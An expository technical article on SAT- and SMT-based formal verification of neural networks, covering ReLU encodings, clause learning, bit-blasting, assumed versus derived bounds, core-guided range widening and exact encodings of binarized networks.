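# Completeness versus speed in SAT-based verification of neural networks

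## Searching for a counterexample with a solver

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to settle whether a trained neural network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried. One family of methods writes the question as a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a general-purpose program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any such values describe an input that breaks the rule, and a proof that none exist is a proof that the rule holds. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the approach to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, whose method handled networks of tens of neurons. By 2017 solvers had handled networks of 1,800 neurons.

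Most networks in practical use are far larger than that, and solvers slow down sharply as formulas grow. The usual remedy is to limit the values that the network's internal quantities may take, which leaves the solver less to search. A proven limit is safe, but a guessed one may exclude the counterexamples the solver was meant to find. The solver then correctly reports that the restricted formula has no solution, even though the network has a counterexample.

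### Neurons, layers and robustness

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. The activation function that matters most for verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron therefore has two phases, linear when the total is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a group of neurons that all take the previous layer's outputs as their inputs. Training fixes the weights and biases, so only the input varies during verification.

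Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two layers of two ReLU neurons, and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, and finally y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9. If the outputs are scores for two labels, the network predicts the first label.

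Researchers most often check local robustness. Given an input x with a known label and a radius ε, the network is locally robust at x if no input within distance ε of x changes the label. For images, distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1. The allowed region contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.1, and a counterexample is any image in that region that the network labels differently. Testing cannot cover every image in the region, because even if each of the 784 pixels could take only three values, the number of images would have 375 digits.

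Other properties come from the network's task. One much-studied network helps aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. One rule requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and much slower. Someone who knows aviation has to write that rule, and Albarghouthi is among those who think this is harder than checking it.

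### The question as a formula

The encoding is a formula that joins three conditions with "and": the input lies in the allowed region, the internal values and outputs are the ones the network computes from that input, and the property fails. The property holds for every allowed input exactly when this formula has no solution, so the same computation can find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

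Suppose both inputs of the small network range from −1 to 1 and the rule is that y₁ never exceeds 5. The encoding contains the two input ranges, the six equations and the condition y₁ > 5. The input (1, −1) satisfies it, with z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2 and y₁ = 6. The solver therefore returns SAT (satisfiable), along with a solution that contains an input that breaks the rule. If the rule is instead that y₁ never exceeds 7, there is no solution, because 6 is the largest value y₁ can reach on this region. The solver then returns UNSAT, which proves the rule. For robustness, the condition y₁ > 5 is replaced by the condition that some other label scores at least as high as the right one.

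The formula represents each ReLU with two conditional statements. If the weighted sum is positive, the output equals that sum. Otherwise, the output is zero. Each neuron and connection adds its own part, so the formula grows in proportion to the network, but the work of solving it grows much faster.

### How a solver searches

A SAT solver works on true-or-false variables and on clauses, which are short lists of items, at least one of which must be true. Albarghouthi works through the three clauses (p or r), (not p or q) and (not q or not r). If the solver guesses that p is true, the second clause forces q to be true, and the third then forces r to be false. This forced reasoning is called unit propagation. Every clause is now satisfied, so the solver returns SAT.

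Suppose we add a fourth clause, (not p or r). Guessing that p is true now forces both q and r to be true, which the third clause forbids. The solver traces the forced steps back to find the cause, using a single rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Two applications of the rule produce the new clause (not p). The solver stores this clause, undoes its guess and continues with p false, r true and q false, which satisfies all four clauses. Adding a fifth clause, (q or not r), rules out this assignment too. This time the solver reaches a contradiction with no guess left to undo, so it returns UNSAT. This cycle of deciding, propagating, learning and backtracking is called conflict-driven clause learning, and Leofante and colleagues describe it as the most common design in modern SAT solvers.

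The solver derives every learned clause by resolution, so a run that ends in UNSAT implicitly builds a resolution proof. The run therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest such proof.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver adds arithmetic reasoning to a SAT solver. It first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and uses the SAT solver to choose which ones hold. A theory solver then checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. Given "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10", the SAT solver treats the two inequalities as unrelated variables and makes both true. The theory solver rejects the pair and returns a new clause that rules it out. Most work on ReLU networks uses linear arithmetic over the real numbers as the theory, although deployed networks round their results.

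### Integers as clauses

A solver can exactly reproduce the arithmetic of networks that compute with integers. The standard technique, bit-blasting, turns every bit of every number into a Boolean variable and every operation into clauses describing a circuit that performs it. An adder handles one column at a time, as in schoolbook addition. In each column, the sum bit is the exclusive-or of the two digits and the incoming carry, and the outgoing carry is 1 when at least two of those three are 1. The circuit also reproduces the machine's overflow. Kroening and Strichman (2016), in *Bit Vectors*, point out that 200 + 100 in eight bits gives 44, because the ninth bit is dropped.

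The formula grows with the bit width of the arithmetic. Brain (2021), in *Further Steps Down The Wrong Path*, counts 14 clauses per bit for an addition. A multiplication needs far more, because it takes one shifted addition for each bit of the multiplier. In Kroening and Strichman's table, an 8-bit multiplication takes 1,001 clauses, a 16-bit one 4,177, a 32-bit one 17,057 and a 64-bit one 68,929, so each doubling of the width roughly quadruples the number of clauses.

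Neural networks are easier to encode because their weights are constants. The number of additions needed to multiply by a constant is at most one less than the number of 1s in its binary form, and often smaller. For example, 127x can be computed as 128x, which is only a shift, minus x. The products must still be added together, and for a neuron with 100 inputs and a 32-bit accumulator, the register that holds the total, this takes 99 additions and so over 44,000 clauses by Brain's count. If the total provably stays between −2,048 and 2,047, twelve bits can hold it and the other twenty only repeat the sign. This is the basic reason why limiting an internal value makes verification faster.

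Size is only part of the difficulty. Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar report in *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* that bit-blasting can already struggle at 32 bits, chiefly because of arithmetic. Liew (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for multiplication in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, proving that any resolution proof that (xy)z equals x(yz) must grow exponentially in roughly the fourth root of the bit-width. A resolution-based solver cannot avoid this growth by making better guesses. Liew also cites an evaluation on multiplier benchmarks in which the modern solver Kissat did no better than MiniSat, which is twenty years old. The theorem concerns products of unknowns, so it does not show that a layer with fixed weights is hard, and it gives no figure for any particular width. It is more relevant to networks that multiply two computed values together, as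 language models do in their attention layers.

### The worst case for ReLU networks

Working over the real numbers avoids bit-blasting, but the problem is still hard. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network has an allowed input that leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time on every instance. Such a method would also make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

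The hard part of the search is choosing the phase of each ReLU neuron. Once every phase is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But fifty neurons already allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of phases. SAT problems can also be translated into questions about ReLU networks. For example, when the inputs are 0s and 1s, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise, so it computes the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃. Enough such expressions can turn any SAT problem into a question about a network, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast SAT solver.

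Guy Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To argue that answers are easy to check, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they never showed that the input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange close this gap by guessing the phases instead. They also repair the translation from SAT, which had trouble with inputs other than 0 and 1. They show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant.

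NP-completeness describes the worst case and does not imply that every network is slow to check. Settling a neuron's phase in advance saves work by leaving the solver one fewer choice. The remaining neurons, whose ranges allow both phases, are called unstable.

### Derived bounds, assumed bounds and relaxations

Interval propagation can settle a neuron's phase by calculating bounds layer by layer. In the small network, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, and z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2. Hence z₁ + 3z₂ lies between 0 and 8. These derived bounds follow from the weights and the allowed inputs. Every run of the network stays within them, so adding them to the encoding removes no counterexample. They may be loose; the true maximum of z₁ + 3z₂ is 6, because z₁ and z₂ cannot both reach 2. Even so, they show that the third neuron's weighted sum is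 never negative, so the solver can replace that ReLU with a plain equation. The fourth neuron is unstable because its sum lies between −2 and 4.

Mixed-integer programming, a common alternative to SMT solving, represents each ReLU phase with a variable that is 0 or 1. This encoding needs valid bounds on the weighted sum of every neuron. Sälzer and Lange note that such bounds are guaranteed only when the property bounds every input.

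Suppose instead that somebody runs the small network on a sample of inputs, sees that z₂ never goes above 1, and adds the assumed bound z₂ ≤ 1 to the encoding. Under this bound y₁ can reach only 4, so a solver looking for y₁ > 5 returns UNSAT, although the input (1, −1) gives 6. A SAT answer would still be reliable, because any solution within the bound is a real run of the network. Bit-vector solvers restrict ranges in this way on purpose. In *Deciding Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Abstraction*, Bryant, Kroening and colleagues encode some numbers with fewer Boolean variables than their width, and do not treat an UNSAT answer at that stage as final.

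A relaxation errs in the opposite direction. If we drop the equations for the first layer and keep only the bounds 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2, the relaxed problem allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. For the query y₁ > 7, the solver returns z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 2, which gives y₁ = 8. No allowed input produces that pair, so the counterexample is spurious. For y₁ > 9, the solver returns UNSAT, which proves that no allowed input makes y₁ exceed 9 in the real network.

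Niemetz and colleagues base a solving method on relaxation, replacing each hard operation, such as a multiplication, with an unconstrained value before the solver looks for a solution. If the solver returns one in which 3 × 6 = 1, they add a fact that excludes the error and try again. They encode the full circuit only when the simpler facts run out. *An Incremental Abstraction Scheme for Solving Hard SMT-Instances over Bit-Vectors* (2020) reports that such over-approximations usually speed up UNSAT formulas but not satisfiable ones.

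| Encoding | What SAT proves | What UNSAT proves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no added limits | A genuine counterexample exists | No counterexample in the allowed region |
| Exact, with derived bounds | A genuine counterexample exists | No counterexample in the allowed region |
| Exact, with assumed bounds | A genuine counterexample exists | No counterexample whose internal values stay inside the assumed range |
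| Relaxation | Nothing until the candidate has been run through the real network | No counterexample in the allowed region |
| Relaxation with assumed bounds | Nothing until the candidate has been run through the real network | No counterexample whose internal values stay inside the assumed range |

### Two meanings of "complete"

People who work on search and people who work on verification use "sound" and "complete" to mean different things, which causes confusion about assumed bounds. A search is complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. An assumed bound makes the search incomplete because it can hide a genuine counterexample. Anyone who then treats the resulting UNSAT as a proof that no counterexample exists has an unsound proof.

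In the verification literature, "sound" and "complete" describe a tool's verdicts. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, consider a verifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang instead define a complete verifier as one that never answers "unknown" and whose "false" answers are always correct. Under either definition, an incomplete tool in this literature typically relies on a relaxation, proves what it can and otherwise gives no verdict.

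Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier can be complete without being sound. For example, a program might only search for bad inputs and answer "true" when it finds none. If the property holds, there are no bad inputs to find, so the program always answers "true" when it should. The same applies to a solver that works under an assumed bound and reports UNSAT as "true". Both published definitions class this solver as a complete verifier, although its search for counterexamples is incomplete.

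Albarghouthi applies "sound" and "complete" to the encoding itself. An encoding is sound if it captures everything the network can do, and complete if it allows nothing else. By these definitions, an assumed bound makes an encoding unsound and a relaxation makes it incomplete.

A tool that uses assumed bounds is unsound if it reports "verified" after UNSAT. Reporting "unknown" instead makes it sound, but it can then find counterexamples but cannot verify anything until someone proves that the network's values never leave the assumed range.

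## Guessing a range and widening it: one neuron worked through

When a solver returns UNSAT under an assumed bound, the contradiction may come from the network or only from the bound. Solver researchers have a standard way to tell which, and a neuron with two inputs is enough to show how it works.

The neuron computes s = 5·x₁ + 3·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers from 0 to 7. It has no bias, rounding or activation function, so s is the value in the accumulator. There are 64 possible inputs, and s ranges from 0 to 56. The claim that s never exceeds 50 is false and has three counterexamples: (6, 7) gives 51, (7, 6) gives 53 and (7, 7) gives 56.

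The exact encoding contains the input ranges, the equation for s and the negated claim, s ≥ 51. The solver returns SAT and one of the three inputs.

### A bound that hides every counterexample

Adding the assumed bound s ≤ 31 lets five bits hold the sum. The solver then returns UNSAT because no number is both at least 51 and at most 31, a contradiction that does not depend on the weights. The bound excludes 26 of the 64 inputs, including all three counterexamples.

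A bound taken from test runs can fail in a less obvious way. If someone runs the neuron on ten random inputs, there is a 62% chance that none is a counterexample. In that case, the largest sum they see is 50 or less, and using it as the bound excludes every counterexample. The solver must then return UNSAT, so its answer adds nothing to the ten tests. This happens whenever the bound and the claim concern the same value. A sampled bound is more useful when the claim concerns a different value, such as an output several layers later, because the solver then searches many inputs that the tests did not cover.

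### A register that wraps around

An encoding can also impose a guessed range by using a register that is too narrow. Suppose it stores s as a 5-bit number and drops any higher bits, so that 32 becomes 0 and 33 becomes 1. All 64 inputs stay in the search, but 26 of them have the wrong sum.

The claim "if x₁ ≥ 2 then s ≥ 10" is true of the real neuron, because 5x₁ is at least 10 and x₂ cannot be negative. But in the 5-bit encoding, the input (7, 0) gives 35 − 32 = 3, so the solver returns SAT with a spurious counterexample. Of the 48 inputs with x₁ ≥ 2, 15 violate the claim in this encoding.

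Wrap-around can also hide counterexamples. A 5-bit number never exceeds 31, so checking the claim "s never exceeds 50" again yields UNSAT. If the encoding also truncates the constant 50 to five bits, it becomes 18, and the solver may return (4, 0), where s is 20. Wrap-around therefore makes both SAT and UNSAT unreliable, whereas an assumed bound makes only UNSAT unreliable. Running (7, 0) through the real neuron shows that it is a spurious counterexample, but an UNSAT answer provides no input to run.

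Wrap-around in the encoding is an error only if the deployed neuron does not wrap. If the neuron has a 5-bit accumulator that drops the higher bits, (7, 0) is a real counterexample, and an encoding with a wider register would miss it.

The 2007 procedure of Bryant and colleagues restricts ranges without causing this error. When a number gets fewer Boolean variables than it has bits, the procedure fills the remaining positions with copies of the highest variable. The adders and multipliers keep their full width, so a sum overflows only if it would also overflow in the original formula. For example, a 4-bit variable encoded with two Boolean variables can take the values 0000, 0001, 1110 and 1111. *An abstraction-based decision procedure for bit-vector arithmetic* (Bryant, Kroening and colleagues, 2009) explains that these values cover both ends of the range, which helps when a formula compares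 a value with a very large constant.

### Putting the guess on a switch

The repair is to make the guess removable and check whether the contradiction depends on it. The encoding gets a new true-or-false variable g, and the clause "not g, or s ≤ 31" replaces the bound, so the bound applies only when g is true. The solver then looks for a solution with g set to true.

If no satisfying assignment exists, the solver can also return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own. A SAT solver finds the core by collecting the original clauses used in its resolution proof. If the core does not include the switch, the contradiction exists without the guess, and the UNSAT answer holds for the real neuron. If the core does include the switch, the answer is inconclusive, and the next step is to widen the range and try again.

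For the claim "s never exceeds 50", the core consists of s ≥ 51 and s ≤ 31. Because s ≤ 31 is the guessed bound, the procedure rejects the UNSAT answer and widens the bound to s ≤ 63, the limit of a 6-bit number. The solver now returns SAT with an assignment such as (6, 7).

The claim "s is never 1" is true because s is 0 when both inputs are 0 and at least 3 otherwise. The proof needs only the equation, the condition s = 1 and the fact that neither input is negative. The condition s = 1 already implies the guess s ≤ 31, so a core without superfluous constraints leaves the guess out. Because the proof doesn't use the guess, the procedure accepts UNSAT in the first round, even though s ≤ 31 is false for 26 inputs.

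The core can contain the guess even when no counterexample exists. The claim "s never exceeds 60" is true, but under s ≤ 31 its formula has two minimal cores. One consists of s ≥ 61 and s ≤ 31, and the other of s ≥ 61, the equation and the upper limits on both inputs. If the solver returns the first, the procedure has to widen the guess to s ≤ 63, where only the second remains. *Incomplete SMT Techniques for Solving Non-Linear Formulas over the Integers* (Borralleras, Larraz and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a drawback of its core-based solver. Which core the solver finds depends on the path of the search, and always returning a minimal core would not solve the problem, since both cores here are minimal.

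Switches also let the solver keep some of its work between rounds. Every clause it learns using the guess contains "not g", so the clause has no effect once the procedure turns g off and introduces a new switch for the wider range. All the other learned clauses remain valid.

### How far to widen

The core shows that the guessed range was too narrow for a proof, but not how much to widen it. For this neuron, a 6-bit range is enough. Raising the bound by one each round, starting from s ≤ 31, would take 20 rounds to reach the first counterexample.

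Bryant and colleagues get the next size from a second formula. They keep the constraints that the core involves, restore every variable to its full width, and replace the remaining conditions with free true-or-false variables. This formula is a relaxation, so if it is UNSAT, the original is too. If it is SAT, the solution must contain at least one value that does not fit the current sizes, because they prove that the second formula has no solution within those sizes. The procedure enlarges the encoding until that value fits.

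For this neuron, the core leaves only the condition s ≥ 51. If the solver picks s = 51, the next round uses six bits. But the relaxed formula doesn't relate s to the inputs, so the solver could also pick a value in the billions, and the next round would use all 32 bits.

Borralleras and colleagues faced the same choice with formulas that multiply unknown integers and may give no range for them. Their method turns each product into a list of cases. If x can only be 0, 1 or 2, then x·y is 0 in the first case, y in the second and 2y in the third, and a solver for linear arithmetic can handle all three. Every extra value in the range adds cases, so an unnecessarily wide range takes more computation. The method starts with a range of −1 to 1 for each variable it needs to restrict, even if the formula allows more, because satisfiable formulas often have solutions with small numbers.

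One of their examples asks for integers t, x, w and y with

tx + y ≥ 4 and t² + x² + w² + y² ≤ 12.

With every variable between −1 and 1, tx + y is at most 2, so the solver returns UNSAT. The core contains the limits on t and x and the upper limit on y, but no limit on w. Widening the upper limit of x to 4 is enough to find the solution t = 1, x = 3, w = 1, y = 1, but the value 4 does not come from the core.

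Their improved method treats the guessed bounds as optional constraints. A Max-SMT solver then satisfies all the mandatory constraints and violates as few of the optional ones as possible. In the example it can return t = 1 and x = 4 with the other variables at 0, which violates only the bound x ≤ 1, so the procedure raises that bound to 4. This is not yet a real solution, because the cases for x² did not cover x = 4, but it indicates how far to widen the range. A variant that minimises the distance outside the guessed ranges performed worse, partly because it widened them too slowly.

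The preference method also avoids the problem of unlucky cores. Without the guessed bounds, the list of cases is a relaxation of the original formula. If this relaxation has no solution, the Max-SMT solver detects that directly, and the procedure can return UNSAT regardless of the guesses.

### When widening ends

For fixed-width integers the loop always ends, because each round widens at least one variable by at least one bit and no variable can grow beyond its full width. A formula with n variables of at most w bits therefore needs at most about n·w rounds. If s starts at 5 bits in a 32-bit accumulator, it can be widened at most 27 times. After the last widening, s has all 32 bits, so the guess excludes nothing and the solver's answer is final. The worst case is slower than solving the exact formula at the start, because the solver has also had to solve all the smaller versions.

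Without a fixed width, the loop may run forever. For example, x² = 2y² with x and y at least 1 has no whole-number solution, because the square root of 2 is not a fraction. A solver that checks x and y up to 10 finds nothing, but this proves only that there is no solution within that range. The same happens at 1,000 and at a million. If a solution existed, steadily widening every range would eventually reach it. Borralleras and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether even a single polynomial equation has an integer solution, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Their procedure returns "unknown" when its time runs out.

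Neural networks with integer inputs in stated ranges do not have this problem. Each weighted sum can take only finitely many values, so a procedure that keeps widening the range eventually covers them all.

### What the method gains in speed

Bryant and colleagues built their procedure into the verification system UCLID and compared it with plain bit-blasting and with STP and Yices, two solvers that had jointly won the bit-vector division of a 2006 solver competition. Each solver had one hour per formula. UCLID was the fastest on seven of the nine formulas. The table shows five of them.

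| Formula | Answer | Widest variable | Largest size used | UCLID | Fastest of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y86-std, a processor model | UNSAT | 32 bits | 4 bits | 1,011 s | 2,084 s |
| C1-P2, a circuit comparison | UNSAT | 14 bits | 2 bits | 4.4 s | none within an hour |
| C1-P1, a circuit comparison | SAT | 65 bits | 2 bits | 3.2 s | 48 s |
| rfunit_flat-64, an Intel hardware check | SAT | 64 bits | 4 bits | 21 s | 154 s |
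| s-40-50, a search for security flaws in C code | SAT | 32 bits | 32 bits | 117 s | 13 s |

The two SAT formulas with large gains have solutions made of small numbers (or numbers at the far end of the range), so the first guess already contained a solution. For the processor model, the first guess gave UNSAT. The second formula, at full width, was less than a fifth the size of the original and was also UNSAT, which settled the question without widening the range.

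The most dramatic result, on C1-P2, is due in large part to a separate shortcut. UCLID replaced multiplication with a function that is exact only when one of the factors is 0 or 1, and this approximation was enough for that formula. On s-40-50, the guessed range had to be widened repeatedly, over eight rounds, up to the full 32 bits. Translating the formula into clauses took 106 of the 117 seconds. Bryant and colleagues attribute most of that time to rebuilding the whole formula in every round, which an incremental version would avoid.

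Nine formulas from hardware and software checking are a small sample, and none comes from a neural network. They do show that guessing helps when a solution with small values exists or when a small part of the formula is already contradictory.

Borralleras and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, allowing 30 minutes per formula. One set held 1,934 formulas from a tool that proves that programs terminate. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, found solutions to 194 of them, and the newer Yices 2 found solutions to 1,830 in almost 80,000 seconds in total. The core-based widening method solved 1,857 in 4,396 seconds, and the preference method solved the same number in 812 seconds.

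On the same set, however, the core-based method never proved a formula unsatisfiable, compared with 67 times for the preference method, 69 for Yices 2 and 70 for Z3. On another set, of 8,829 formulas, the core-based method proved 15 unsatisfiable, compared with 202 for the preference method and 764 for Yices 2. Widening is therefore strong at finding solutions and weaker at showing that there are none. For verification, it is a good way to look for counterexamples, but proving a network safe is likely to need something else, at least where the formula multiplies unknowns.

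### Bounds that a theorem justifies

Sometimes we can work out in advance how large a range has to be. A small-solution theorem guarantees that if a formula of a certain kind has any solution, it has one in which every value lies below a limit that can be computed from the formula. Searching up to that limit is therefore enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

The simplest case is a formula that only compares variables for equality. With n variables, n different values are enough, because only the pattern of equal and unequal variables matters, and n values can reproduce any such pattern. For example, three variables that must all differ need three values, and a solver that allows only two would wrongly return UNSAT.

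For linear inequalities over the integers, Seshia and Bryant (2005), in *Deciding Quantifier-Free Presburger Formulas Using Parameterized Solution Bounds*, start from a limit due to Christos Papadimitriou. With n non-negative variables, m inequalities, coefficients of size at most a and constants of size at most b, it is

(n + m) · (1 + b) · (m·a)^(2m+3).

The question about the neuron reduces to three inequalities, 5x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 51, x₁ ≤ 7 and x₂ ≤ 7, over two non-negative variables. The formula gives a limit of 5 · 52 · 15⁹, or about 10¹³, which takes 44 bits per variable, although three are enough. The number of inequalities is in the exponent, so the limit soon becomes too large to use as inequalities are added. For one of Seshia and Bryant's test formulas, which has 263 inequalities over 28 variables, the limit takes more than 5,000 bits per variable.

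Their improvement uses the fact that most inequalities in software verification only limit one variable or the difference between two, as in x − y ≥ 3. The size of a solution to a linear system depends on determinants of its coefficients. When every row of a matrix contains one +1, one −1 and otherwise zeros, the determinant is always 0, 1 or −1, however many rows there are. Only the other inequalities can make it grow. If there are k of these, each with at most w variables, the limit becomes

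(n + 2) · r · (b + 1) · (a·w)^k, where r is the smaller of n + 1 and m.

The exponent is now k. For the neuron, k is 1, because only 5x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 51 is not a plain limit or difference. The result is 4 · 3 · 52 · 10 = 6,240, which needs 14 bits including a sign. The formula with 263 inequalities, where k is 5, needs 36 bits. Further refinements, such as using each inequality's own largest coefficient instead of the overall maximum, reduce the 36 bits to 21.

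Seshia and Bryant tested the limit on ten formulas of this kind, from a project that checks C programs for security flaws. Their solver translated each into clauses at 21 to 24 bits per variable and finished all ten in under four seconds each. ICS, a solver that combined a SAT solver with linear programming, failed to finish three of them within an hour. On three formulas from another project, ICS took at most 0.05 seconds, while Seshia and Bryant's solver took up to 17 seconds, nearly all of it spent writing out the clauses.

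For the ten formulas, 8 bits per variable would have been enough, but finding this out with an earlier version of the guess-and-widen loop took much longer than solving the formulas with the larger, proven limit. On some satisfiable formulas, moderately reducing the number of bits slowed the SAT solver down, apparently because large solutions were easier to find than small ones.

These limits fall between derived and assumed bounds. Like an assumed bound, they may exclude real solutions, but they keep at least one if any exists. For the neuron, every counterexample to "s never exceeds 50" has a sum of at least 51, and (6, 7) reaches exactly 51. Adding the bound s ≤ 51 removes the other two counterexamples but keeps (6, 7), so the solver still returns SAT. This guarantee holds only for that claim. For the claim "s never exceeds 52", the same bound makes the solver return UNSAT, although (7,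 6) and (7, 7) are both counterexamples.

A similar theorem holds for whole ReLU networks. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, explain it for networks that compute with exact fractions and for properties made of linear inequalities. If such a network has a counterexample, fixing each ReLU neuron in its phase on that input leaves a solvable linear program. Any solvable linear program has a solution whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the size of the program, so the network has a counterexample of at most that length.

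The theorem limits the length of the numbers but does not give a practical bit-width. In a quantised network, every input has a fixed number of bits, so a counterexample, which is a list of inputs, is short. It can be much longer than the problem's description when the width is part of the question and the property can refer to individual bits. For example, a width of 1,000 takes four digits to write, but a single input of that width takes 1,000 bits. Verification is then PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Alsmann and colleagues show that a polynomial amount of memory is also enough when the network uses fixed-point numbers.

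When the weights are integers and the input ranges are stated, there is usually a more direct way to find a large enough range than a general theorem. Interval propagation gives the range 0 to 56 for this neuron, so a search using a 6-bit register will not miss a counterexample to any claim about the neuron.

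## Binarized networks: exact formulas with small counting thresholds

In a binarized neural network, every weight and every neuron's output is either +1 or −1. Interval propagation is trivial because a neuron with n inputs sums n products, giving a number between −n and n. These networks suit phones and small embedded devices because each weight takes one bit of memory and bit operations replace most of the arithmetic. They also suit SAT solvers because each neuron applies a counting rule that clauses can express exactly. In 2018, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used this to translate whole networks into Boolean formulas with no approximation.

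### From a weighted sum to a count

A binarized neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum plus its bias is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Each product of an input and a weight is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. If m of the n inputs agree with their weights, the products add up to m − (n − m), or 2m − n. With a bias c, the neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

m ≥ (n − c)/2.

Because m is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up changes nothing. The rounded value is the neuron's threshold.

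Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, give an example with three inputs and the weights +1, −1 and +1. Batch normalisation, whose constants are fixed after training, rescales the weighted sum before its sign is taken. Here it subtracts 1 from the sum, multiplies by 0.1 and adds 0.1, so the result is at least 0 exactly when the sum is. The bias is effectively 0, and the threshold is 3/2 rounded up, which is 2.

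To write this as logic, let the variable xᵢ be true when input i is +1. The first and third inputs agree with their weights when x₁ and x₃ are true, and the second agrees when x₂ is false. The neuron's output y is true exactly when at least 2 of x₁, "not x₂" and x₃ are true. These are literals, meaning variables or their negations. A rule that determines an output by counting true literals is a reified cardinality constraint.

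The example's second neuron has weights −1, −1 and +1. Its rescaling adds 1 to the sum, multiplies by 0.1 and adds 0.2, so the result is at least 0 whenever the sum is at least −3. The sum is never below −3, so the counting threshold is 0, the output is always +1, and a constant can replace the neuron in the formula.

The bias can change a neuron's threshold greatly. A neuron with 100 inputs has a threshold of 50 with no bias and 3 with a bias of 94. A very high threshold is as convenient as a very low one, because "at least 98 of 100" fails once three literals are false.

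The output layer has no sign step, and the network picks the label with the highest score. The difference between two scores is again a weighted sum of +1s and −1s, so the condition that a wrong label scores higher than the right one is also a counting rule.

### The sequential counter

A standard SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the 2018 encoding turns each rule into a small circuit called a sequential counter. The counter has a Boolean variable r(i, j) for every i up to n and every j up to the threshold b, and r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if r(i−1, j) is true, or if both the i-th literal and r(i−1, j−1) are true. Four clauses express this for each pair (i, j), and the neuron's output equals r(n, b).

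Suppose all inputs to the three-input neuron are +1. The literals are then true, false and true, so the running count is 1, 1 and 2. The variable r(3, 2) is true and the neuron outputs +1.

The size of the counter is proportional to n·b, the number of inputs times the threshold. For a neuron with 100 inputs, a threshold of 50 requires about 5,000 extra variables and 20,000 clauses, while a threshold of 3 requires about 300 variables and 1,200 clauses.

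The counter treats all counts of b or more alike, because the output depends only on whether the count reaches b. Inputs with a count above b stay in the search and get the right output, whereas an assumed bound of b, like those in the previous section, would exclude them.

Narodytska and colleagues tested the encoding on networks with four hidden layers, one of 200 neurons and three of 100. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with pieces of photographs behind them. An extra first step converted each grey pixel to +1 or −1, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. For each of 200 correctly classified images per data set, the SAT solver Glucose spent up to 300 seconds looking for a change of at most 1, 3 or 5 grey levels per pixel that altered the label.

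To save time, the search first changed only the half of the pixels that most affected the network's output. If that found nothing, a second search covered all the pixels. The restriction was safe because an UNSAT answer from the first search was not treated as final.

The formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. With changes of one grey level, Glucose settled 180 images on MNIST, 179 on the rotated digits and 191 on the digits with backgrounds. An integer programming solver using the same counting rules settled 130, 125 and 143. On the digits with backgrounds, Glucose proved 138 of the 200 images robust at one grey level and 20 at three. At three levels, it found genuine counterexamples for 87 images and ran out of time on the other 93.

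A variant of the search used the layered structure of the network. The solver first picked a possible output of the first layer, then checked whether the remaining layers could turn it into a wrong label. If they could not, the unsat core identified which part of that output ruled out a wrong label, and the solver excluded every output that shared that part. This variant was faster on average, although it settled fewer MNIST images than the plain search.

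### Why the formulas were still hard

By 2020 Narodytska and colleagues had identified two reasons why solving was slow. First, the rules are dense. No weight in a binarized network is 0, so every input appears in every rule. Second, the solver can deduce little from a neuron's rule while the neuron's output is unknown. Suppose the rule is "at least two of three literals" and one literal is already false. If the rule had to hold, the solver could conclude that the other two are true. But since the output may be true or false, the other two can still take any values, and the solver has to guess.

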